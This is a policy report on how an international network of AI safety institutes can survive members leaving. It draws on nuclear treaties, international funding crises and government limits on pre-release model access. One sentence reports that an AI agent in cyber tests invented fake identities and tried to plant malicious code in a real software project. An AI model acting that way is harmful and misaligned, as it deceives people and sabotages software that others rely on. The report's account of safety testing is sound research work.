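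The most worrying gap concerns Iran's most highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60% when the bombing began, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. By the agency's measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. By mid-November 2026 inspectors had not checked the stock for 17 months, though the agency's target is to check it every month. The agency has seen vehicles in images of the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran stored some of this uranium, but it cannot tell what they were doing.

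Iran and the Western powers disagree about who is to blame for the halt in inspections. Iran's ambassador Reza Najafi argues in Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that holding Iran responsible reverses cause and effect. Associated Press reports that Iran refuses to discuss inspections while the American president threatens its nuclear sites. Iran also objects to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling and cite Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning.

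Iran's complaint has some force, because inspections stopped when the bombing began, and two of the governments demanding access or supporting the demand have attacked the sites. But it does not explain the restrictions Iran imposed in 2021 and 2022, years before the bombing, and it does not explain very well why Iran has sent no written account of its uranium, which would not require a visit. An honest account would, however, reveal to Iran's enemies where the uranium is. The IAEA holds that cooperation cannot depend on the removal of threats, and it may well be right about the law, but in practice a government is unlikely to hand over a record that others could use to attack it.

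Iran was still in the treaty in late November 2026, but it may leave. Lawmakers submitted an exit bill in September, as Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reports. On 23 November the head of the parliament's national security committee said that members would pass an exit law quickly once the leadership decided on it, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026). If Iran formally left, the IAEA would lose little information that it has not already lost, but after three months it would no longer have a legal basis for requesting the missing information.

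### Clauses that drafters can choose

If a member of the International Network stops cooperating, its reasons will probably be much more ordinary than Iran's or North Korea's, such as a budget cut or a new minister. Drafters can still borrow from the nuclear clauses if they identify which ones depend on the departing state's goodwill.

The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, and the test-ban treaty requires six. If a treaty has no exit clause but still permits withdrawal, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires at least twelve months' notice. A network should set a notice period long enough to replace any member, which could well mean a year for a leader of joint tests. North Korea's reuse of its 1993 notice suggests that a member that suspends its notice and later decides to leave should have to give the full notice again.

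A notice period protects the remaining members only if the departing one keeps cooperating during it. North Korea expelled the inspectors before it announced its exit, and the American health agency stopped communicating with the WHO just after the order to leave. Governments also stop taking part without leaving, as the United States did at the IAEA for some months from 1982. The exit terms therefore need a second trigger based on conduct, such as two missed deliveries in a row. A fixed date is better than a vote on whether a member has "failed to cooperate", because such a vote can start a quarrel with a member that is only late.

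**Fixed terms.** The NPT originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that this trial period let states learn how the treaty's benefits would be distributed before they committed permanently. A review date could reassure a hesitant AI institute in the same way. But the review should not let one member end the work for everyone, as a single veto did to the North Korea panel.

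**Survival clauses.** A survival clause keeps a duty in force after membership ends. The standard NPT safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state belongs to the treaty, so its safeguards end when the state withdraws. An older kind of agreement avoids this problem, at least on paper. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reproduces its rules, which let the IAEA safeguard particular facilities, equipment or material that a state receives through a supply agreement. These safeguards last until the state returns the items to the supplier, uses them up or makes them unusable for nuclear work, so leaving the NPT does not cancel them.

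North Korea accepted safeguards of this kind on a research reactor in 1977, but they did not bring any inspectors back into the country after 2009. A duty that survives withdrawal gives the other states a stronger legal case, but inspectors still need the withdrawing state to let them in.

The idea can work better in an AI network, because many of the network's goods are easy to copy. If the right to use a set of test questions is attached to the questions themselves, the remaining members can keep using them after the author leaves. They already have the file and need nothing more from the author.

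**Return of equipment.** In 2009 the Security Council encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to demand nuclear goods back if a buyer ends its safeguards agreement. The goods may still be hard to recover. When an international consortium gave up building the reactors promised in the Agreed Framework, North Korea kept vehicles and machinery that workers had to leave on the site. A return clause makes sense for borrowed computers or secure storage devices, but it is of little use for files, since nobody can prove that a former member has deleted every copy.

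**Liability for earlier breaches.** Under the Vienna Convention, ending a treaty does not cancel obligations that arose while it was in force. The Security Council applied the same principle to the NPT in 2009. This prevents a state from escaping blame by leaving just after others catch it, as North Korea tried to do. But other states have to prove the breach, so the rule's effect depends on the evidence they collected before the exit. For AI institutes, the most likely serious breach is a leak of secret test questions or a company's confidential information, so duties of confidentiality should also outlast membership.

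**Control of the records.** Under the older safeguards rules, the IAEA can publish more than summary lists only if its board decides to and all the states directly concerned agree, so a state that has stopped cooperating can keep the agency's findings private. Before each test, an AI network should agree on what the other members may publish later without asking again. It also has to keep to that agreement, because the dispute with Iran suggests that members share less when they expect others to exploit what they send.

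States have been discussing stricter withdrawal terms for the NPT for two decades without adding any to the treaty. The Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024) still covered "discouraging withdrawal".

One recent proposal for AI would be far harsher on states that stay outside. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training. They argue that a halt works only if it covers every country. The coalition would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful AI chip, outside monitored facilities. It would use export controls and sanctions against states that refuse, and disrupt dangerous projects if necessary. A state that left the treaty would still face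 this pressure, but if it expelled the inspectors it would still have its chips, much as North Korea still had its fuel rods.

The International Network has no need of such terms. One country that trained a superintelligence could defeat the whole purpose of that treaty, whereas one institute that stops testing leaves nine others that can carry on. Koremenos argues in *The Continent of International Law* (2016) that states fit the terms of their agreements to the problem they are trying to solve. Here the problem is to keep work going, so the exit terms can be mild and short:

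1. A member may leave on twelve months' written notice. If it suspends the notice, the full period starts again.
2. If a member misses two agreed deliveries in a row, the others may reassign that task. The member keeps its seat.
3. Within 30 days of a joint test, each member sends its records to at least two other members.
4. The remaining members may keep, use and build on anything a member has shared, within the limits on publication agreed before the test.
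5. Duties of confidentiality and responsibility for earlier breaches continue after a member leaves.

Sending the records promptly would help most, because a member does it while still cooperating. The other promises matter less in a voluntary network, where no court would enforce them. Institutes that want binding terms could put them in contracts with each other. The rule on missed deliveries would not have applied to the United States in July 2025, because it had missed only one joint exercise. A second absence would have allowed the other members to plan without it.

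### Whether easy exit encourages exit

An exit clause works partly as insurance, because it allows states to accept obligations whose burdens they cannot foresee. A cautious diplomat might still prefer not to write one, since a clear procedure makes leaving easier and more respectable, and a government that had never considered leaving may start to. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer takes this worry seriously in *Exiting Treaties* (2005), which counts more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. Helfer argues that if exit is too easy, states will leave whenever keeping their promises becomes burdensome, but if it is too hard, fewer will join and those that do will promise less.

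The NPT gives little support to the objection that an exit clause encourages members to leave. Its parties have been able to leave on three months' notice for more than half a century, and of about 190 only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. This evidence is limited, because a state that leaves the NPT can expect sanctions or even an attack, while one that left the International Network would suffer little more than embarrassment. But Debre and Dijkstra's finding that withdrawal clauses had no effect on whether organisations survived also counts against the objection. Leaving out the clause would not keep members in, either. The Network has no exit terms now, and the United States still stopped taking part in its joint tests.

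Planning to continue without a member can make its threat to leave less effective, because a member that knows the others can manage without it has less to bargain with. This is different from making it easy to leave. North Korea's 1993 notice of withdrawal was a very successful threat. Within 19 months, North Korea had won direct talks with Washington and the promise of two reactors, largely because the other governments had no other way to monitor its plutonium.

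This reply does not cover a government that wants to leave to save money. Such a government makes no demands, and a good backup may encourage it to go, since it can reason that the others will fill the gap. The best protection is to make membership worth the cost, and reserving detailed results for contributors would help.

Planning also carries an early risk. If a dependency table shows that only one member holds a function, that member can see how much it could demand. The others should train a second holder soon after they draw up the table, before anyone has a reason to use the information.

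## Paying for and leading the network when its largest member stops

Training a second team to lead a test costs money, and the member best able to pay may be the one the others fear will leave. Several older organisations have gone without their largest contributor's money, and their accounts show how much of the shortfall the other members covered and which work suffered first. The International Network has no common budget, but its members still have to replace staff, computing and coordination when the country supplying them stops.

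### Three kinds of contribution

An *assessed contribution* is a membership fee set by an agreed scale, based mostly on the size of each country's economy. A *voluntary contribution* is whatever a donor chooses to give, often for a purpose the donor names. An *in-kind contribution* is people, equipment or software that a member supplies instead of money.

Assessed contributions usually fail by arriving late. The member still owes the money, but the organisation can't use it to pay salaries until it arrives. Sometimes a member's own law guarantees a shortfall. The UN charges the United States 26.15% of its peacekeeping costs, but a 1994 US law caps payment at 25%. About 4% of the US bill therefore goes unpaid even when the government pays all that the law allows. Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026), which summarises a report for Congress, puts the US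 peacekeeping debt at $2.95 billion.

Voluntary contributions can vary much more from year to year than membership fees. According to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization*, total American payments to the WHO ranged from $163 million to $816 million a year over a decade. Most of that variation probably came from voluntary money, because the American fee was about $130 million in both 2024 and 2025. Donors also restrict how an organisation may use their gifts, so it can't move the money to work that has just lost funding.

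Whether an organisation keeps an in-kind contribution after a member leaves depends on whether the member gave it or lent it. The CTBTO's *Voluntary Contributions* (2025) lists software from the Norwegian institute NORSAR, a xenon detector on loan from France, and experts provided at no charge by four countries, including Russia. If these donors left, the CTBTO would still have the Norwegian software, though perhaps without updates, but France could take back its detector and the experts would go home.

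### What the others would have to pay

If a member that pays a share *s* of the budget leaves, the others, who were paying 1 − *s*, must cover *s* as well. To keep the budget unchanged, their payments must rise by *s*/(1 − *s*). That is an increase of 28% if the departing member paid 22% of the budget (0.22 ÷ 0.78), and 67% if it paid 40%.

| Share of the member that leaves | Rise in the others' payments | How long a reserve of 10% of the budget covers the gap | Part of the budget still funded with no rise |
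|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 12 months | 90% |
| 22% | 28% | 5½ months | 78% |
| 40% | 67% | 3 months | 60% |
| 45% | 82% | under 3 months | 55% |

A *cap* on any one member's share reduces the shortfall if that member leaves, but the others pay more from the start. In a network with a budget of $10 million and one member paying 40%, a cap of 22% would raise the others' bill from $6 million to $7.8 million. If the large member then left, they would have to find another $2.2 million. Their total increase is $4 million with or without the cap, but with the cap they pay almost half of it before the member leaves. All the members have to agree to the cap and write it into the scale of contributions. The American cap on peacekeeping payments is only a national law, so it produces arrears rather than a lower assessed share.

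A *reserve fund* works best against late payments, which refill it when they arrive. If a member leaves permanently, the reserve can fund *staged cuts*. If a member paying 22% left the same $10 million network, a reserve of $2.1 million would let the others spend $9.2 million in the first year and $8.5 million in the second, before settling at $7.8 million. This would give staff time to finish their tests and hand over their work. However, members may treat the reserve as a reason to put off deciding what to cut.

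*Paying for essential functions first* costs almost nothing to arrange. The members rank the network's functions before anyone leaves, then fund them in that order until the money runs out. If the essential functions cost less than 60% of the budget, they can survive the loss of a member that pays 40% without the remaining members paying more. This fails if donors have restricted their money to functions lower on the list, so the essential work should be paid for from unrestricted fees.

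For an AI network, a ranked list and a modest reserve seem more worthwhile than a cap, which matters only if there is a large common fund. The formula also assumes that one member's contribution can replace another's. That holds for money, but nine members can't each supply a ninth of a cybersecurity team. One member has to build the team, and the others can at most help pay for it.

### How the WHO filled part of its gap

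After the American announcement, the WHO raised its fees and cut its budget by a much larger amount. The WHO's *Assessed contributions* (2025) describes a "78% model", in which the organisation calculated every country's fee as usual, then removed the 22% American share from its expected income instead of passing it to the other members. In May 2025 its members approved a 20% rise in fees, the second in a series they had agreed on in 2022.

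To keep its fee income level, the WHO would have had to raise the remaining members' fees by 28%. The 20% rise brings in about $90 million a year, according to eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal*, or roughly 70% of the American fee. More than half of that comes from China, whose bill rises by $50 million to $138 million in the WHO's draft tables. The UN had just raised China's share from 15% to 20%, and with the United States gone, China owes about 26% of the fees the WHO expects. The WHO has replaced part of the American fee by relying more on China, and if China left too, the other members would have to pay 34% more to keep fee income level.

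The loss of voluntary money was larger. Health Policy Watch reports that the United States was due to provide $751 million for 2024–25, of which $490 million was voluntary. It had given $1.28 billion over the previous two years. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and $1.7 billion of the smaller budget was still unfunded when its members approved it.

According to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*, the WHO laid off nearly a quarter of its staff. Think Global Health cites a WHO report showing that the workforce fell by almost 10% in 2025, to 8,569. The lower percentage may exclude people who left after 2025. Some surveillance work moved to Germany. The influenza vaccine meetings continued throughout, but sample shipments suffered.

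Non-payment continued after the cuts. Health Policy Watch reported that by May 2026 the WHO had collected only about 70% of its fees and was owed more than $184 million for 2025. The outlet put the unpaid American fee for that year at $130.3 million, which would account for most of the shortfall.

### The American boycott of the IAEA, and late payment since

The United States also stopped paying the IAEA in 1982, but rejoined within months. On 24 September, delegates to the agency's annual conference rejected Israel's credentials by one vote, and the American government suspended its participation and payments in protest. Hans Blix, then the agency's head, told the UN General Assembly's *71st Plenary Meeting* (1982) that American participation in the agency was "vitally important for its well-functioning".

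The Christian Science Monitor's *US tries to get back into UN's anti-A-bomb agency* reported five months later that the United States owed $14.5 million and that the IAEA had enough cash to last until November 1983. Research on better safeguards was at risk much sooner. American national laboratories did much of this work, and a congressional source warned that they would break up their teams if no money came by 1 April. That could have set the research back by six months or more. A cash reserve would have kept the inspectors at work, but it couldn't quickly have replaced the research teams at laboratories such as Los Alamos.

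The United States returned fairly easily. Congress had allowed a payment of $10 million once the IAEA's board certified that Israel could take part fully. Israel had never lost its membership, so the two sides mainly had to agree on the form of the certificate. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (5)* (1983) reported on 24 February that President Reagan had decided to end the boycott. American officials had wanted to keep politics out of the agency, but one of its staff told the newspaper that the walkout had led to "much more" politicking.

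The IAEA's problem now is that members that have not left are paying late. World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns* reported that in September 2023, with members owing more than €200 million, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said it would run out of money in a month. In June 2026, the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* repeated a new warning from Grossi that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half the members had not yet paid for the year. The agency evidently found enough money to continue, since inspectors were still visiting Iran's Bushehr plant in September.

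APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, written by two former officials in the field, says that the United States and China are together responsible for 45% of the budget and increasingly pay late. It calls the delays "bullying behaviour". By the formula above, the other members would have to pay 82% more to cover both countries. A member loses its vote only when it is more than two years behind, so paying ten months late does not trigger this penalty.

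The large payers have also pressed for "zero nominal growth", which freezes a budget in cash terms. At 3% inflation, a frozen budget buys 14% less after five years, even if every member stays and pays in full. The IAEA has made up some of the difference with voluntary contributions, but APLN points out that these can give donors too much influence over what the agency does.

A budget shortfall can threaten work in the field. In November 2026 the organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, mostly because of American arrears. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that the organisation may have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria.

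### The case for not paying

The United States has fallen behind on its dues to the CTBTO, the test-ban organisation, before. The Washington Times (2007) reported that it owed $38 million, more than a year and a half of dues, and had just lost its vote. The government objected in principle only to paying for on-site inspections, about $800,000 a year. Much of the rest went unpaid because of budget cuts and a missed paperwork deadline, and nobody could explain why $14 million that Congress had approved never reached the organisation.

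Officials in the Bush administration who opposed the treaty were untroubled because the United States, as a signatory, would keep receiving the monitoring data whether or not it paid. The penalties were the loss of its vote and a ban on hiring Americans, and neither cut off the data. This is a strong argument for any government that considers only its own costs. Intelligence officials replied that the CTBTO could put stations in countries where the United States could not, and the organisation feared that other members would copy the Americans.

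DiNanno makes a fuller case in *America Needs to Rethink Its Commitments to the CTBTO*, written during the Biden administration, before DiNanno became the official who accused China of a secret test. DiNanno argues that the United States owes nothing to a treaty it has not ratified, and that an "interim" body has lasted nearly three decades without slowing any adversary's nuclear programme. DiNanno adds that American taxpayers pay twice, with $29 million a year going to Vienna and millions more going through the Pentagon to run the American stations, while governments that block their own stations' data face no penalty. DiNanno wants the money tied to clear targets and wants the CTBTO to pay most of the cost of the American stations, but does not call for ending all payments.

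The complaint about paying twice has some merit. If a fee scale ignores members' in-kind contributions, the best-equipped member has reason to feel cheated, so an AI network that charges fees should credit staff time and computing against them at agreed values. The complaint about accountability also has some merit, because Russian stations went silent in 2019. But a smaller budget would not have brought them back online, and the shared records later allowed scientists outside the American government to examine DiNanno's own accusation against China.

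The American government's complaint that the WHO made "unfair payment demands", which Clinical Trials Arena quotes, is harder to judge. In 2025 the WHO charged the United States 22% of all fees and China 15%, a gap an American could call unfair. But China's share rose to 20% the next year, just as the United States was leaving.

Withholding money can also win reforms, as UNIDO's restructuring after the American exit showed. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* treats tying American money to UN reform as an option open to Congress. A member may also withhold money from agencies it considers useful. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, discusses reported limits on funding for two agencies whose work the State Department itself had described as advancing American security.

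The CTBTO's income has weakened again. CTBTO reports that it collected about 84% of its fees in 2025, down from about 95% in 2024. That left it roughly $22 million short. CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists the United States among 20 states that had paid only part of their 2025 fee by the end of that year. In August 2026, the American fee for 2026 was still outstanding, and CTBTO listed China as having paid only part of its fee for the year.

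The CTBTO can keep unspent money if its members agree, while the UN's rules make it return unspent money to its members. When dues come late, the UN delays spending and must then hand back some of the delayed spending as a surplus. CP24's *Guterres warns of UN’s ‘imminent financial collapse’* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres blamed this rule, together with unpaid fees, for the risk of "imminent financial collapse". The CTBTO's members let it keep $12.4 million of a $26.1 million surplus from 2022–23, mostly to maintain stations. A network with a reserve should have a rule that lets it keep savings without asking its members each time.

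### From American to British leadership

Leadership of the International Network passed from the United States to Britain in December 2025 without a visible break, and the American institute hosted the San Diego meeting that confirmed the change. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* committed Britain to leading work on more detailed guidance during 2026, and the members finished the first such guidance that July.

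Little is public about the coordinator's resources. Neither that article nor the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* mentions a budget, a secretariat or staff for the Network. AISI refers to the British role "in 2026" but does not say when it ends, who chooses the next coordinator or what happens if Britain stops. The San Diego meeting took place alongside a large research conference, and the members planned the next one around a summit in India, which probably saves money. Staff paid by AISI presumably do the daily work.

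Having no secretariat protects the Network in some ways. The Network charges no fees, so no member can fall behind on them, and a government that dislikes international bureaucracy has little to attack. Members can also transfer the leadership to another member quickly, without amending a treaty or relocating an office.

But nobody outside the members' own institutes has the job of chasing late work, keeping the records or finding a new donor. According to Debre and Dijkstra, these tasks help large secretariats keep their organisations alive. Britain was already hard to replace as a tester, and because it is also the coordinator, its withdrawal would deprive the others of the member that would normally organise the response.

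A deputy coordinator from another country would remove much of this risk for very little money. The deputy would keep copies of the records, calendar and contact list, and would take over automatically if the coordinator missed two scheduled meetings. Canada or Japan would suit the role better than Singapore, which already leads some of the tests alone. If the work grows, two or three members could each lend one person to a small shared office, which would stay open with fewer staff if one of them withdrew.

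### Consensus, votes and coalitions of the willing

When a body decides by consensus, any member can hold up a decision, so deciding nothing is often easiest. In February 2026 the WHO's executive board was expected to advise on the American and Argentine exits. It avoided the American one, and only Israel among its 34 members commented on it, according to AFP's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026). AFP's *WHO members note Argentina's withdrawal letter* (2026) reports that in May the full assembly "noted" Argentina's letter of withdrawal. That word let governments that disagreed about Argentina's right to leave accept the same text.

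Vagueness of this kind can be useful because it leaves options open, but it is much less useful when someone has to run a test next month. Majority voting would be quicker, but a vote on a political question can drive out a large member, as the decision on Israel, decided by a single vote, did in 1982.

If willing members can act without the rest, a reluctant government can neither stop the work nor be outvoted. The AI institutes' third joint exercise went ahead this way with nine of the ten members. However, a report by four institutes has less authority than one by ten, and small members may find that the richest ones choose every subject.

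Consensus makes sense for admitting members and for any statement in the Network's name, but any three members should be free to start an exercise, provided they invite all the others and name the participants in the report. The Network should avoid voting on a member's political conduct.

### Early signs of trouble

Late payment is usually the first sign of trouble that outsiders can measure. Vacancies tend to rise later, because managers stop hiring when they doubt they can pay. In 2025, the CTBTO's collection rate fell by about eleven percentage points while its vacancy rate dropped below 5%, so anyone watching only vacancies would have thought the organisation was getting stronger.

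The number of members that have paid is a poor measure of a network's finances. Only 104 of the CTBTO's 187 members had paid in full by the end of 2025, but full and partial payments together covered 84% of the money due. A network should compare the share of money due that it has received by a fixed date with the share received by that date in earlier years, and look separately at its two or three largest payers.

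The International Network has no fees to track, so its coordinator would need other signs:

- A member delivers its part of an exercise late, or sends less than it promised.
- A replacement attends the technical meetings several times running, or nobody does.
- An institute leaves its senior posts empty or fills them temporarily. The British institute had an interim director when Britain became coordinator, which proves little by itself but would matter if it lasted.
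- A pledge is about to expire with no successor. South Korea's four-year promise of research money, made in late 2024, should end around 2028.

Any one of these may have a harmless explanation, but two together should prompt a private call and a check that someone else can do the member's work.

### Taking a member back

The WHO's constitution has no general provision for leaving. When seven Soviet-bloc countries announced their withdrawal in 1949 and 1950, the organisation refused to accept it and listed them as "inactive members". In the mid-1950s it let them return without reapplying for membership, after they paid a fraction of their arrears. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed the worldwide campaign that eventually eradicated smallpox, which suggests that accepting partial payment was worthwhile.

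The American case is legally different. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided it had paid its dues for the current year. It has not paid, so the WHO still treats it as a member, according to Gian Luca Burci, a former WHO legal counsel quoted by Health Policy Watch. In May 2026 a committee of the World Health Assembly agreed to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if about $280 million remains unpaid, but this threat is weak because the US government says it has already left.

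The debt may matter more if a later American government wants to return. At the 2026 rate, the American fee would be about $152 million a year. If the WHO kept charging it, the debt would pass $1 billion by the end of 2030, and a president who favoured the WHO would have to ask Congress for all of it. The WHO has already taken this money out of its budget, so it could accept a fraction of the debt, as it did from the Soviet bloc, without making new cuts.

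Members that paid throughout may reasonably object that a discount rewards those that didn't. A compromise is to charge an absent member a small fixed share of its fee for each year away and the full fee from the day it returns. A second absence within ten years could carry a higher charge, to discourage governments from leaving whenever money is tight.

The AI institutes have no debts of this kind, and nobody would gain from asking a returning member to catch up on tests that are already out of date. A returning member should be able to rejoin by letter at the start of any exercise, after accepting the current confidentiality rules. If another member has taken over one of its tasks, that member should keep the lead until the exercise ends. The returning institute would first take part without leading, which would also show whether it can still do the work.

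## Writing model access agreements

Members of the International Network can replace each other's money and coordinators, and probably each other's test leaders, but they cannot replace an unreleased closed model, because the company that owns it decides who may see it. Institutes therefore negotiate pre-release access with each developer separately. A well-drafted agreement can protect the tests an institute has started and the results it holds, but the developer's own government can still cut off the supply of new models, as happened to Britain in September 2026.

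### What each side gets

Almost all of this access is voluntary. AISI cannot demand access to a model, and CAISI, the American institute, works through agreements that developers choose to sign. It signed its first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024.

An institute gets much more than an early copy of the public product. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, in configurations that customers never see, along with internal security information. It said the researchers also worked with early safeguards and with data from classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests, while looking for ways around these protections.

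Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with some or all safeguards removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. When a model refuses to write an attack program, it may lack the ability, or its safeguards may have blocked the request. The difference matters if somebody later steals the model or gets around its safeguards.

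A developer benefits from an access agreement because skilled government testers attack its model and report what they find while it can still change the product. Anthropic changed its defences in response to government researchers' findings. CAISI can also bring in experts from other agencies and test in classified settings, which few private testing firms could offer. And the developer can tell customers and lawmakers that a government has examined its model.

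Either side can end a model access agreement, but the institute has more to lose because it could then test only models that customers already have, while the company could still sell its product. This gives the institute a reason not to embarrass the companies that supply its models, so the two sides should agree, before the first test begins, on what the institute may publish.

### The American position in 2026

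On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit new instructions from the Secretary of Commerce. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST described CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in the US government.

A month later, on 2 June, President Trump gave other agencies authority by signing Executive Order 14409. It tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. They also decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", and the NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

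In a letter of 26 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd cited a Wall Street Journal report that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd supports the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI keep working and, as far as possible, keep publishing. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's public tests had exposed weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

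*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that the government had since completed a voluntary framework for testing how well models can hack before their wide release. But companies may have had less choice than "voluntary" suggests. In July, CNBC's sources said the administration was deciding who could use the most capable models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays their account that Anthropic and OpenAI both needed government approval for the lists of partners allowed to use their restricted cybersecurity models. The White House maintained that the companies took part voluntarily.

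These changes matter to the Network even if CAISI never leaves it. The NSA and the Treasury are not members, and an institute in Canada or Kenya can't use a classified result. If the reported instruction was real and still applies, CAISI could attend every meeting and test every new model without telling its partners anything about what it found. The guidance that the members finished in July covers methods, so it doesn't settle whether CAISI can share its findings. The American entry under pre-release testing in the dependency table should therefore record whether CAISI can share its results as well as whether it can produce them.

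### How Britain lost early access and regained it

The United States had already interrupted foreign access once that summer. In June it placed temporary export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users (Kelly 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Talks on restoring access began on 12 June, according to a company statement reproduced in Constellation Research's *Anthropic says Mythos 5 gets approval for small set of select customers*. American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 back first. The government lifted the restrictions after about three weeks, according to iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*.

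Anthropic launched the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September and offered it only to approved American organisations. The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not tested it beforehand, although similar American bodies had. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

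On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) says the stated reason was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Stan reports that an American official told Politico "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's unbroken access to Anthropic's earlier models, unless the US government had reviewed those quickly enough for both governments to finish before release.

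The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had dropped the request, and credited private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister (summarised in Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Narayan confirmed the next day that testing would continue and said he was "very confident" that AISI would see the latest models. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

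It is still unclear why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The company said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad, which suggests that the government influenced the decision. Anthropic also had its own reason to withhold the model, because an agent running on Mythos 5 had invented fake identities and tried to plant malicious code in a real software project during AISI's cyber tests that summer. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations afterwards. Ticong notes that the US government had restricted Mythos 5 to American organisations too, yet AISI was able to test it. The two explanations call for different remedies, since better security at AISI would address Anthropic's concern but not the US government's.

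### What AISI could still test, and what has happened since

AISI still had other models and results to work with after Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in September. On 9 September it was still receiving unreleased models from other companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026). It also had its results on Mythos 5. Like any customer, it could have tested Fable 5.1, the generally available version of the model underlying Mythos 5.1, although safeguards block much of the most sensitive work on Fable.

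The situation after 24 September is less clear. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts the 22 September launches as a second time AISI went without access, but this relies on the reported request, and neither company has confirmed which models it held back. Politico reported that the request covered OpenAI and Anthropic. The Telegraph's account of the reversal also includes Google DeepMind, so the hold may have been wider than first reported.

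Since then OpenAI, at least, has given AISI more than ordinary customers get. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports tests on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that testers ask a model to break into. This range had stronger defences than AISI's earlier one and no planted weaknesses. Both models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which presumably required OpenAI's help. AISI published the results after the models' release, so they don't show when testing began or prove that AISI had either model before the public did.

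There is less public evidence about AISI's access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* announces a newer model for vetted organisations and does not mention British testing. AISI wrote in December that it expected to test other laboratories' models "in the future". That could equally mean that AISI planned to run them on the new range later or that there was a gap in access. Narayan's confidence in October is the best public evidence that Anthropic's models are available to AISI again.

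### Why more agreements may not help

An institute that loses a supplier will naturally want to sign up several. This works very well if the suppliers fail independently. If each agreement has a probability *p* of failing when the institute needs it, the probability that all *n* fail at once is *pⁿ*. When *p* is 10%, three agreements leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of having no access.

Now suppose that one government can stop every developer from sharing, and that it does so with probability *q*. The chance of losing everything becomes:

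*q* + (1 − *q*) × *pⁿ*

However large *n* becomes, this never falls below *q*. The table uses a *q* of 5%.

| Number of agreements | Chance of losing all, if they fail independently | Chance of losing all, if one government can also stop them together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

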